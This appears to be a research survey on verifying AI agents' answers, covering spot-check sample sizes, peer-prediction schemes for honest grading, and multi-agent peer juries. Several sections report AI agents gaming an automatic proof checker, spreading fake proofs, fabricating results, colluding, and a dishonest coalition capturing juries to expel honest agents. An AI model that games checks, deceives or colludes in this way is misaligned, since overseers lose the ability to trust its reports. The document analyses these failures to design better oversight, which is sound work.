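The number of checks an operator needs depends on how much the grades have already established. If the agreement between graders determines their reliabilities up to the mirror solution, the checks only have to decide between two labellings. Suppose the weighted vote is right 90% of the time under the correct labelling, and therefore 10% of the time under its mirror image. An operator who checks five random answers and picks the labelling that matches more of them will choose wrongly less than 1% of the time.

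If the graders share errors, their agreement is misleading and the operator has to test each grader separately. By Hoeffding's inequality, 15 checked answers are enough to show that a grader with 90% accuracy is better than chance, with at most a 1% risk of error. A grader with 70% accuracy requires 58 checked answers, and one with 60% accuracy requires 231. One checked answer tests every agent that graded it, so a larger team doesn't necessarily need more checks.

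Checked answers can also set the weights in a weighted vote. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, gives a grader that was right on c of n checked answers a weight of log[(c + 1)/(n − c + 1)]. A grader that was right on 15 of 20 has a weight of 0.98. One that was right on 5 of 20 has a weight of −0.98, so the vote reverses its verdicts and counts them just as much.

Li compared keeping all the judges with keeping only the most accurate ones. In both cases, Li used a curve fitted to the checked answers to convert the weighted vote into a probability, then scored it by log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. On a benchmark with 104 judges, the full panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 checked answers, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. The loss fell sharply at around 30 checked answers, but Li attributes this to the type of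 curve, not to a general minimum number of checked answers.

These losses are too low to take at face value. On another benchmark, the full panel had an average loss of 0.016. Each prediction that favours the wrong option adds at least 0.69 to the total, so at most 2.3% of predictions can have been wrong. Yet the panel was right only 73.9% of the time before Li fitted the curve, and fitting it should mainly adjust confidence. A likely explanation is that the correct option nearly always had the same label in the data, so the fitted curve could favour that label. If so, the figure of 75 checks is not a reliable guide to how many an operator needs.

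Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, study how far cheap grades can replace checks when the operator wants to know how often one agent is right. If the operator has m checked answers and also has a judge's grades for M others, the variance of the best standard estimates is approximately

θ(1 − θ)/m · [1 − ρ² · M/(m + M)],

where θ is the agent's true accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

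Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then ρ² is about 0.48. With 100 checked answers and no grades, the standard error of the agent's estimated accuracy is 4.6 percentage points. Adding an unlimited number of grades reduces it only to 3.3 points, the same as checking about 193 answers without grades. The error doesn't fall further because the operator also has to estimate the judge's error rates from the same 100 checks.

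If the operator knew those rates exactly, 100 checks and 1,000 grades would be as good as 581 checks. But rates measured on one agent may not apply to another, and Shen and colleagues show that an error in the assumed rates leaves a bias that more data doesn't remove. Their method instead restricts the rates to a range that the checked answers make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses. Estimating separate rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident increased the reduction to about 30%.

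Rare lies require far more checking. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust does not stop a computer that sends a virus once in every 100 downloads. If an agent answers 1 in 100 questions falsely, an operator has to check 299 random answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer. The agent also must not know which answers the operator will check, unless the operator has another way to keep it honest, such as rewards that favor honest reports.

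## Peer prediction as a test of truthful answers

Rewards can encourage honest reports even if the operator never checks an answer. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) showed how to do this for people who review products. Their method, peer prediction, scores each report by how well it predicts another reviewer's report. Two recent designs apply the idea to language models.

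### Predicting a peer instead of agreeing with it

Rewarding graders for agreeing with each other would be simpler, but it penalizes those who honestly report a minority view. Suppose half of all answers are right, and graders pass 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. (Miller and colleagues use the same numbers for products of high and low quality.) When a grader finds a fault in an answer, there is still a 54% chance that the next grader will pass it, so the first grader does better by reporting a pass.

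Under peer prediction, the operator turns each report into a forecast of the next grader's report. A pass implies a 71% chance that the next grader will pass the answer too, and a fail implies a 54% chance. The operator then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their real probabilities. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The grader that found a fault has an expected score of −0.69 if it reports a fail and −0.75 if it reports a pass, so it does better by reporting truthfully. Adding a constant can make every score positive without changing which report does better.

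Miller and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is then a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that if all the others are truthful, any agent that misreports lowers its own expected score.

The theorem assumes that the operator knows how often answers are right and how often graders pass right and wrong answers, and that the graders share these beliefs. For an answer of a given quality, the graders' errors must be independent, and a pass and a fail must lead to different forecasts. The graders must also care only about their expected score. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that gains something else by lying, such as a better rank for an ally.

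### A language model as the forecaster

An operator rarely knows these probabilities, especially for long written answers, so Qiu and colleagues get them from a language model. Several participants answer the same question. In each round, one is the source, another is the target, and a separate model, called the expert, predicts what the target wrote.

1. The expert sees the question, along with three earlier questions and the target's answers to them. The operator records the probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer.
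2. The expert does the same again, but this time it also sees the source's answers to all four questions.
3. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The participants take turns as source and target. With P(j) for the probabilities of expert j, the score of source s is the sum, over all targets t and experts j, of

log P(j)(answer of t, given answer of s) − log P(j)(answer of t).

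For example, suppose an expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% without the source's answer and 60% after reading it. The source scores log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10. If the source had misled the expert and lowered the probability to 10%, it would have scored about −0.69.

The method relies on an asymmetry between agents that know more and agents that know less. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who falls for the trick can't help anyone predict the right solution.

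Qiu and colleagues prove that if all agents and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. A second theorem doesn't assume shared beliefs but needs a large and varied pool. Suppose the questions have four options, one agent's answer changes the probability of another's by at most a factor of 2.7, and agents' beliefs differ by at most the same factor. The theorem then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts, far more than the experiments used, to ensure with 95% confidence that no agent can gain more than 0.1 per comparison by lying.

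Neither theorem covers collusion. Both also apply to agents that pursue a high score, so they do not guarantee that a model never trained on the score will score badly for lying. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and tested the second directly.

### One, two and three deceivers out of four

The researchers combined seven public test collections into 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They rewrote the questions so that all needed free-form answers, and used the answer keys only to check the results. The deceptive participants were ordinary models instructed to give false but very convincing answers. A further step deleted any admission that an answer was false.

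In one test, four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and one, two or three of them were deceptive. The outcome depended on the expert.

| Deceptive participants | Expert with 7 billion parameters (Mistral) | Expert with 0.36 billion parameters (SmolLM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| 2 of 4 | Deceptive answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
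| 3 of 4 | Deceptive answers score higher | Mixed results |

The method needed an honest majority with the larger expert but not with the smaller one. A plain count of agreements could not work without that majority. The method may have done so because false answers vary more than true ones.

With the smaller expert, a participant also generally scored higher if it switched from deception to honesty while the others stayed as they were, even when three of the four were deceptive. This is more useful to someone who trains models on the score than to an operator who must pick out the one honest agent from a single set of scores.

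### Weaker experts and stronger participants

Qiu and colleagues then varied the sizes of the models, using experts of 0.135 to 7 billion parameters and participants of 2, 8 and 27 billion. The scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were larger relative to the expert, and when there were more participants.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same expert models to rate each answer from 1 to 10 as ordinary judges. The judges' ratings predicted honesty worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

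The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can work out most answers alone, so the source helps it little. If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 80% without the source and 90% with it, an honest source scores only 0.12, compared with 1.10 in the example above. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage.

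The trend also appeared when the participants came from three different model families. It appeared again with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback rather than from a prompt.

It is not a reliable rule for choosing an expert, though. Another test had only two participants, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher when both were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters.

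| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67.3% |

At 80% per question, 26 independent questions are enough to tell the two copies apart with at most a 1% chance of error. With the 3-billion-parameter expert, asking more questions would only make the operator more certain of the wrong conclusion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one.

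### Where peer prediction does worse

The results are weaker for finding correct answers than for finding honest ones. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | 0.135 billion | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
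| Ordinary judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers. An operator with a capable and trustworthy judge would do better to use that judge than peer prediction.

All of these correlations are low. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome, but that explains only part of it. If half the answers were right, a normally distributed score that perfectly separated right from wrong answers would still reach a correlation of about 0.8.

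Averaging scores over a whole subject gives a clearer signal in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction also takes more computing time than an ordinary judge. One run over the full set of questions, with two participants and one expert, each with about 8 billion parameters, takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for the judge.

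### Training a deceptive model back to honesty

Qiu and colleagues also used the score to repair a model. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The only expert was a SmolLM model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model.

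This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also did better than training on an ordinary judge's ratings, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

However, three of the four participants in training were honest, so the experiment does not show that the method can repair a model when most of its peers are deceptive.

### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEG, a method in which one model answers questions and several others, called discriminators, report whether each answer is correct. PEG rewards the discriminators instead of the model that answers.

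The payment depends on batches of questions, which PEG splits into two groups. For each group and each pair of graders, the operator counts four things:

- a, the answers that both graders pass;
- b, the answers that only the first passes;
- c, the answers that only the second passes;
- d, the answers that both fail.

The determinant of this two-by-two table is ad − bc. PEG multiplies the determinants from the two groups and adds up the products over all of a grader's peers.

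Suppose two graders judge eight answers, divided into two groups of four, each with two right answers and two wrong ones. The second grader is truthful and makes no mistakes.

| First grader | Determinant in each group | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports correctly | 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4 | 16 |
| Passes everything | 2 × 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Inverts every verdict | 0 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4 | 16 |

If a grader passes a share r of the answers it believes are right and a share w of those it believes are wrong, its misreporting multiplies each expected determinant by r − w. Its expected payment is therefore (r − w)² times that of a truthful grader. If the grader reports at random or passes every answer, r equals w, so its expected payment is zero.

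Chen and colleagues conclude that no strategy beats truthful reporting, whatever the other graders do. This result requires at least two graders and at least four questions of a similar kind per batch, and each grader must use the same strategy on all of them. The paper also assumes that the graders' judgements are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. But Kohli's nine judges also ran separately, and their errors were strongly correlated.

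### How PEG learns, and how much it gains

The graders start from their own verdict probabilities and adjust them in small steps towards higher payments, without changing the underlying models. Chen and colleagues prove that each grader's average payment approaches that of the best fixed strategy. They also prove that if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the strategies converge to a truthful equilibrium.

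The theorem assumes that graders start from a truthful reference strategy and stay close to it, so it applies only near truthful reporting. The proof also assumes that the payment is concave there, meaning that successive improvements add less and less. With the formula (r − w)², they add more and more, so this part of the argument doesn't hold for a grader with constant r and w. Learning would probably still reach the truth if r starts out greater than w, because the payment then rises with r and falls with w. If r starts out smaller than w, the same rule pushes the grader towards inverting every report.

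In the experiments, three models with about 7 billion parameters each, two from DeepSeek and one from the Qwen family, graded the answers. The table shows the accuracy of their majority vote before and after ten rounds of PEG, and the accuracy of the best of three other ways of ranking answers.

| Benchmark | Before | Best alternative | PEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 84.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
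| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 70.7% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 50.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA, hard science | 9.2% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on the middle two are large. On GPQA, PEG scored below 25%, the expected score from random guessing on four-option questions.

The weaker graders improved most. On ARC-Challenge, one DeepSeek model rose from 57.2% to 86.2%, while the Qwen model rose from 82.9% to 85.0%. All three models ended within about a percentage point of one another, so much of the gain seems to come from weak graders moving towards the group.

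Errors that the whole group shares can remain after this process. In one case from the paper, the answering model gave a mouse running from a coyote as an example of learned behaviour. All three graders accepted this at first, and two still did after PEG. None of the graders was deliberately untruthful, so the experiment does not test how PEG handles graders that are.

### Swapped labels

In the last row of the payment table, a grader that inverts every verdict earns as much as a truthful one. Swapping pass and fail reverses the sign of each determinant, but PEG multiplies two determinants, so the signs cancel.

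An older rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh does better against a lone inverter. As *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes it, two graders earn a point if they agree on a shared answer and lose a point if their verdicts on two different answers match. The penalty removes the reward for agreeing by chance. The table compares three rules when graders make no mistakes and half of the answers are right.

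| Behaviour | Plain agreement | Agreement above chance | Determinant score, as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are truthful | 1 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Only one inverts | 0 | −0.5 | 16 |
| Both invert | 1 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Both pass everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the mirror solution, and no rule in the table distinguishes it from the first row. With more than two labels, there are more ways to swap them. Four labels, for example, can be arranged in 23 ways other than the true one.

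An operator who looks at the determinants before multiplying them can at least recover the information that PEG discards. A consistently negative determinant shows that one of the two graders is inverting its reports, but not which one. PEG avoids the problem in practice by starting with models that mostly try to report correctly.

### Agreement without information

Truthful reporting is never the only equilibrium, because every peer-prediction scheme also has an uninformative one, as Shnayder and colleagues note. If all the other graders ignore the answers, an honest observation can't help an agent predict their reports, so the agent gains nothing by making one.

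Graders can even score higher by always reporting a pass than by telling the truth. In the first example, where graders pass 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, truthful graders score about −0.63 on average. If everybody always reports a pass, each report predicts another pass with 71% probability, and because the other grader always does report a pass, each grader scores −0.34. A grader that switched to reporting a fail would score only −0.62, so no grader gains by switching.

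PEG and the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule remove this temptation by giving no reward for passing everything. Doing so is still an equilibrium under both, but truthful graders get a higher reward. The method of Qiu and colleagues has a similar safeguard. If every participant always gives the same answer, an expert that has learned this can predict the answer without the source, so the source gets no reward.

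On finer scales, graders can again gain by misreporting. Two graders who use a five-point scale often differ by one point, and under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule they can earn more by treating neighbouring grades as the same. The rule reliably favours truthful grading only if one grader's seeing a given grade makes every other grade less likely for the second grader. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 104 peer-graded questions from online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three grade levels and for none with more. Their own rule counts any two grades that tend to occur together as a match, which removes the gain from merging them.

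### Coordinating on something cheap

These safeguards assume that each agent can observe only one thing about an answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that a grader can also see an answer's length, formatting or spelling, which take almost no effort to judge. Graders who base their verdicts on length give reports that vary between answers but agree with one another on each answer, just as good graders' reports would.

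Suppose half of the answers are right, and two truthful graders are each right 80% of the time with independent errors. They agree on 68% of answers, so they score 0.18 under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule. If both instead mark the longer half of the answers as right, they always agree and score 0.5, even if length is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Under PEG, graders who go by length score almost eight times as high as truthful graders.

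A single grader that returned to honest work would also not gain, because its verdicts would be unrelated to those of its peers and would earn it nothing. This is consistent with the proof by Chen and colleagues that truthful reporting is always best, because the proof compares only different ways of reporting the same observation.

Gao and colleagues turn the objection into a theorem about rules that use only the agents' reports and don't require knowing the probabilities in advance. Suppose agents could observe two things, and reporting the first earns at least as much reward as reporting the second. The rewards stay the same even if the operator wants the second, because they depend only on the reports. If observing the second also takes more effort, every agent is better off reporting the first. The theorem does not cover the original method of Miller and colleagues, in which the operator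 knows the probabilities.

Human students might settle on a signal that is easy to check, to save time. Language models may instead share a preference for long or polished answers, like the teaching assistants in Della Penna and Reid's example who reward neat handwriting. The models would then coordinate their grades without planning to.

### A few checked answers

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose is to have a trusted evaluator check some of the answers at random. A grader earns a reward for matching the trusted verdict on these answers, and a fixed payment on all the others. It then doesn't matter what its peers do. The smallest share of answers that the operator has to check is

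p = cost of careful grading / (reward for careful grading − reward for cheap grading),

where both rewards are for checked answers.

In the example above, suppose the trusted evaluator is always right and the effort of grading carefully is equivalent to losing 0.05 of reward per answer. With the same correction for chance, a careful grader earns 0.3 on a checked answer and one who grades by length earns nothing. The operator therefore needs to check one answer in six, about 17%, to make up for the effort of careful grading.

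Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction on the unchecked answers never reduces the number of checks needed, for any of the suitable schemes they knew of. With the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, the operator in the example would have to check at least 60% of the answers before truthful grading became better for the group, because the peer payments reward agreement on length and the checks have to outweigh them.

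### What the newer designs can reply

Shnayder and colleagues answer that low-effort signals are harmless if the intended observation produces the strongest correlation between graders. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the intended observation yields 0.18 and the low-effort signal yields 0.5. Under a pass/fail rule, graders earn the highest possible payment by reporting any easy-to-see feature that looks the same to all of them and splits the answers in half.

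PEG's rewards depend only on the graders' reports, so the objection applies to it directly. Its best defence is the restriction to strategies near a truthful starting point and the small number of rounds. These limits may well keep the graders from drifting towards a low-effort signal, but the protection then comes from models that the operator already trusts, not from the rewards.

Qiu and colleagues have a stronger reply, because their expert is not one of the agents under test. The expert reads the question and the full text of the answers, and it sees three of the target's earlier answers before it considers the source, so a habit that appears in every answer, such as a stock phrase, should earn the source little credit.

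A habit that changes with the question is harder to rule out. If two liars derive their false answers from the same hidden rule, a weak expert may be unable to work out the rule alone, so one liar's answer would help it predict the other's. The liars' answers would then be useful to the expert for the same reason honest answers are. Testing experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, gives some protection, but it requires a limited amount of ground truth.

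It is also unclear how well either design would work under longer training. Qiu and colleagues trained their model on a fixed set of scored answers, so it could not try new ways of raising its score.

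## Peer juries in Google DeepMind's 100-agent experiment

Checked answers are easy to get when a computer can verify the work, as it can with a formal mathematical proof. Google DeepMind has published two studies of 100 agents working on such proofs. In the first, some agents cheated, and others reported them but could not stop them. In the second, agents could withdraw false proofs and expel offenders, and juries of their peers decided when to do so.

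Davide Paglieri and five co-authors posted the first study, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, on 3 September 2026. *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* followed on 4 December, with newer models and many more runs.

### How the false proofs spread

The agents in the September study ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their task was to prove 71 conjectures written in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes the set-up. Each agent had its own mathematical persona and a separate workspace. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library. An automatic checker examined each submission and added the proofs it accepted to the library. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect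 it, but only the checker enforced the ban.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely proved 37 of the conjectures. One agent then found a flaw in the checker that let false proofs pass. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the other 34 conjectures, about twice as fast as before.

The library helped the cheating spread, because every false proof that passed became an example for all the agents to study. Agents also shared the method in messages, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, and some that were reluctant at first gave in to competitive pressure.

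Constantin reports that 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter pushed back. Renascence (2026), in *Deepmind put 100 AI agents in a room*, also mentions "converts" but gives no separate figure for them. The agents that pushed back checked the false proofs, warned their peers, boycotted the task and filed complaints. The technology site tbreak reports that no human had tipped them off. However, nobody was monitoring the complaint channel, and the protesting agents could not enforce the rules.

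These shares come from one run and could be quite different in another. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a small society of agents and found large differences between runs with identical rules.

### What the reports could have shown

The objectors outnumbered the cheaters, so their reports could have been enough to identify the false proofs, depending on how an operator treats the agents that said nothing. Suppose all 25 objectors fail a particular false proof, the 14 cheaters pass it, and the other 61 agents give no verdict. Of the verdicts given, 64% are fails, but if the operator counts silence as approval, 75% of the agents accept the proof.

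An agent that says nothing may have checked the proof and found nothing wrong, or may never have looked at it. The checker had accepted the proof, which gave agents a reason not to look. A jury avoids this ambiguity by requiring particular agents to examine the evidence and vote.

### Adding the power to punish

The December study again used 100 agents and 71 Lean conjectures, but most of its agents ran on two versions of Gemini 4, Hydrogen and Argon. *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

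| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No tools for peer judgement | 44–50% of all proofs were fraudulent |
| Tools for peer judgement | Agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents |
| Peer juries, with a dishonest coalition of about half the agents | The coalition could take over juries and expel honest agents |
| Independent or "police" juries | More resistant to takeover than peer juries |

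The first row is consistent with the September run, in which 34 of 71 proofs (48%) were false. The agents in the second row were not specifically told to monitor one another, so they used the tools on their own initiative.

There were many runs overall, but an average of only five or six per condition. If a set of rules works in all five of its runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (95% confidence limit). The record of retractions is more convincing if it holds across many conditions.

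Other agents have been less willing to expel their peers. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let language models write and vote on laws for a shared fishery. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those laws down. Their willingness to sacrifice a member also depended on how scarce fish were and on a single sentence in the instructions. Agents may find it easier to expel a cheat from a mathematics project than a fisher who needs to eat.

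### How often a coalition controls a jury

EconoTimes does not give the size of the juries or explain how the system chose jurors. As an illustration, suppose that each case goes to five jurors drawn at random from all the agents, and that three votes decide it. If a share p of the agents is untruthful, the chance of an untruthful majority is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five untruthful jurors. The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five jurors are untruthful. The table gives the result for juries of different sizes, assuming each draw is independent.

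| Untruthful share of agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 | Jury of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 83% |

Larger juries help only while the coalition of untruthful agents is in the minority. When the coalition makes up 40% of the agents, it still controls about one case in six, even with 21 jurors. Once it has a majority, larger juries strengthen its control.

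A coalition with less than half of the agents can also repeat an accusation before new juries. If 20% of the agents are untruthful, an honest agent accused ten times has about a 45% chance of facing at least one jury that the coalition controls. If 40% are untruthful, two accusations raise the chance above one half. A rule against retrying a case without new evidence would therefore matter as much as jury size.

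Expulsions also change who can serve on later juries. Suppose a coalition of 40 faces 60 honest agents, only the coalition makes accusations, and a jury with an honest majority always acquits. After about 50 accusations on average, the coalition will have expelled 20 honest agents, leaving it with half of the group. From then on, it will win most of its cases. Honest agents can prevent this by getting coalition members expelled first, as they apparently did when there were few offenders.

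When the two sides start with 50 agents each, early verdicts can decide the outcome. The coalition controls 60% of juries if it expels ten honest agents before losing any of its own, but only 40% if it loses ten members first.

Requiring four votes out of five makes wrongful expulsion less likely but makes it easier for liars to protect one another, since two liars on a jury can block a conviction.

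| Untruthful share of agents | Liars can expel an honest agent | Liars can block a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 40% | 9% | 66% |
| 50% | 19% | 81% |

An operator could require more votes for harsher penalties, such as three to retract a proof and four to expel an agent. A retraction is easy to undo if the proof turns out to be valid, but an expelled agent can no longer vote or defend its work.

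The calculation also assumes that every agent is equally likely to serve, but a coalition has an obvious reason to volunteer, while an honest agent may prefer to work on its own proofs. If the September agents, 14% of whom were untruthful, had formed random juries of five, only about 2% of juries would have had an untruthful majority. If only the 14 cheaters and the 25 objectors had volunteered, the figure would have been 25%.

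Jurors may also approve false work without belonging to a coalition. *PROVE* (2026) studied agents that review one another's work and receive feedback that rewards them for accepting claims without evidence. A 27-billion-parameter model learned from this feedback to collude in 65% of test sequences. Fewer than 200 training interactions reduced the rate to 1%, with no detectable change in how often the agents completed their tasks. The trained agents still received the misleading feedback but no longer based their verdicts on it. This is encouraging for an operator who can train the jurors, but it does not address an agent that someone else has trained to lie.

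### Independent and appointed juries

Independent jurors help because a coalition cannot increase its share of the jury by recruiting or expelling agents in the main group. Suppose an outside pool contains 10% untruthful agents. A random jury of five from this pool has an untruthful majority 0.9% of the time, whether the coalition makes up 20% or 80% of the agents being judged. The operator still needs a reason to believe that the outside pool is mostly truthful.

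A permanent "police" jury carries a different risk. If the operator draws five agents at random from a group that is 40% untruthful, the chance of an untruthful majority is 32%, the same as for any other random jury. With new jurors for every case, about a third of the juries would have an untruthful majority, but a permanent jury with such a majority would decide every case. A permanent jury is better only if the operator chooses its members more carefully, for example by testing them on proofs whose validity is already known.

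*Guardrails Between Agents* illustrates the danger of relying on an appointed authority. A central host protected the other agents only as long as it was honest. When the host's organisation cheated, no agent proposed removing any of its members, even though the rules allowed this. In the same experiments, offenders targeted the agents that had reported them. Punishment had no observable effect on an offender's later behaviour, which suggests that expulsion protects the group mainly by removing the offender. However, all the agents used the same model, and a prompt had led the main offender to misbehave, so other agents might respond differently to punishment.

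Anonymous accusations would make revenge harder, but they would also protect a coalition that makes false accusations. A safer rule for mathematical work might be to accept an accusation from any agent, anonymous or not, if it identifies a fault that others can reproduce.

### Proofs that agents can check

As in the theorems on arbitrary false reports, a coalition of half the agents defeats any method that relies only on verdicts. In a Lean project, however, an honest agent can also show exactly where a false proof fails, and an operator can rerun the check. The result would rule out the mirror solution, in which the accusers are the liars, because that solution implies that the proof is valid.

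The coalition in the December study could still win because a jury's vote, not the proof, decided the sanction. The takeover therefore resulted from a weakness in the decision rule, and did not show that the truth was unknowable. An operator could limit a coalition's power by letting any agent appeal to a full automatic check that overrides the jury.

*OPAL* (2026) shows how much enforcing checks can matter. Its coding agents rewrite existing Lean proofs to reduce the computation needed to process them, and a set of rules tests whether each rewritten proof still proves the original theorem. The researchers ran 30 tasks with the rules enforced, 30 with the rules as advice and 30 without them.

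| Rules | Accepted results | Fabricated results among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | 26 | 0 (0%) |
| Advisory | 27 | 2 (7%) |
| None | 27 | 13 (48%) |

The zero in the first row is true by definition, because "fabricated" means that the full set of rules would reject the result. The other two rows show that advice alone prevented most of the fabrications, but a few agents ignored it or failed to apply it.

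Automatic checks can also have gaps, as the September study demonstrated. Juries are useful for finding a flaw in the checker that its designers did not foresee. Once the operator has repaired the checker and rerun it on every proof in the library, the jury's opinion of those proofs no longer matters.

Even a perfect checker could not show whether an agent that submitted a false proof was dishonest. Most of the failures that *OPAL* analysed came from agents that wrongly believed they had succeeded. A jury can therefore retract a proof based on the check alone, but it has to judge whether the error was deliberate before it expels the agent. Submitting another false proof after a peer has explained the fault is much better evidence of intent than a first mistake.

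### Claims that no agent can check

If an agent reports a conversation that no other agent witnessed, or forecasts an event years away, the jurors have nothing to rerun. Even truthful jurors will then make mistakes. The table assumes that each truthful juror is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that untruthful jurors always vote for the wrong verdict. It shows how often a random jury of five reaches the wrong verdict.

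| Untruthful share of agents | Truthful jurors can check the claim | Truthful jurors are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 20% | 6% | 39% |
| 40% | 32% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% |

When jurors can check a claim, the jury is right more often than not as long as fewer than half of the agents are untruthful. With the weaker jurors, this limit falls to about 29%. Below the limit, larger juries would be more accurate if jurors' errors were independent, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

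Reviewing scientific papers is close to this second kind of judgement, since reviewers have to assess a paper's importance as well as its correctness. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested language models on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, as summarised in *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (Newsroom America, 2026). Eight models from different developers together missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings converged but did not move closer to human ratings.

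In a separate test, nine models acted as adjudicators and decided whether to accept each paper. They unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read reviews by other models, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The conferences may have been wrong about some of these papers, so these figures are not error rates. But they suggest that a jury can be unanimous because of the evidence it was given.

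The accused agent may not defend itself either. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a system for climate research in which several models review the code that a worker agent writes. When two reviewers independently made the same false criticism, the worker deferred to them and introduced errors into correct code. A jury that treated the change as an admission of guilt would have punished an agent that was right. The worker's code could be tested against known results, but for a claim with no such test, a jury could not tell this deference from an honest correction.
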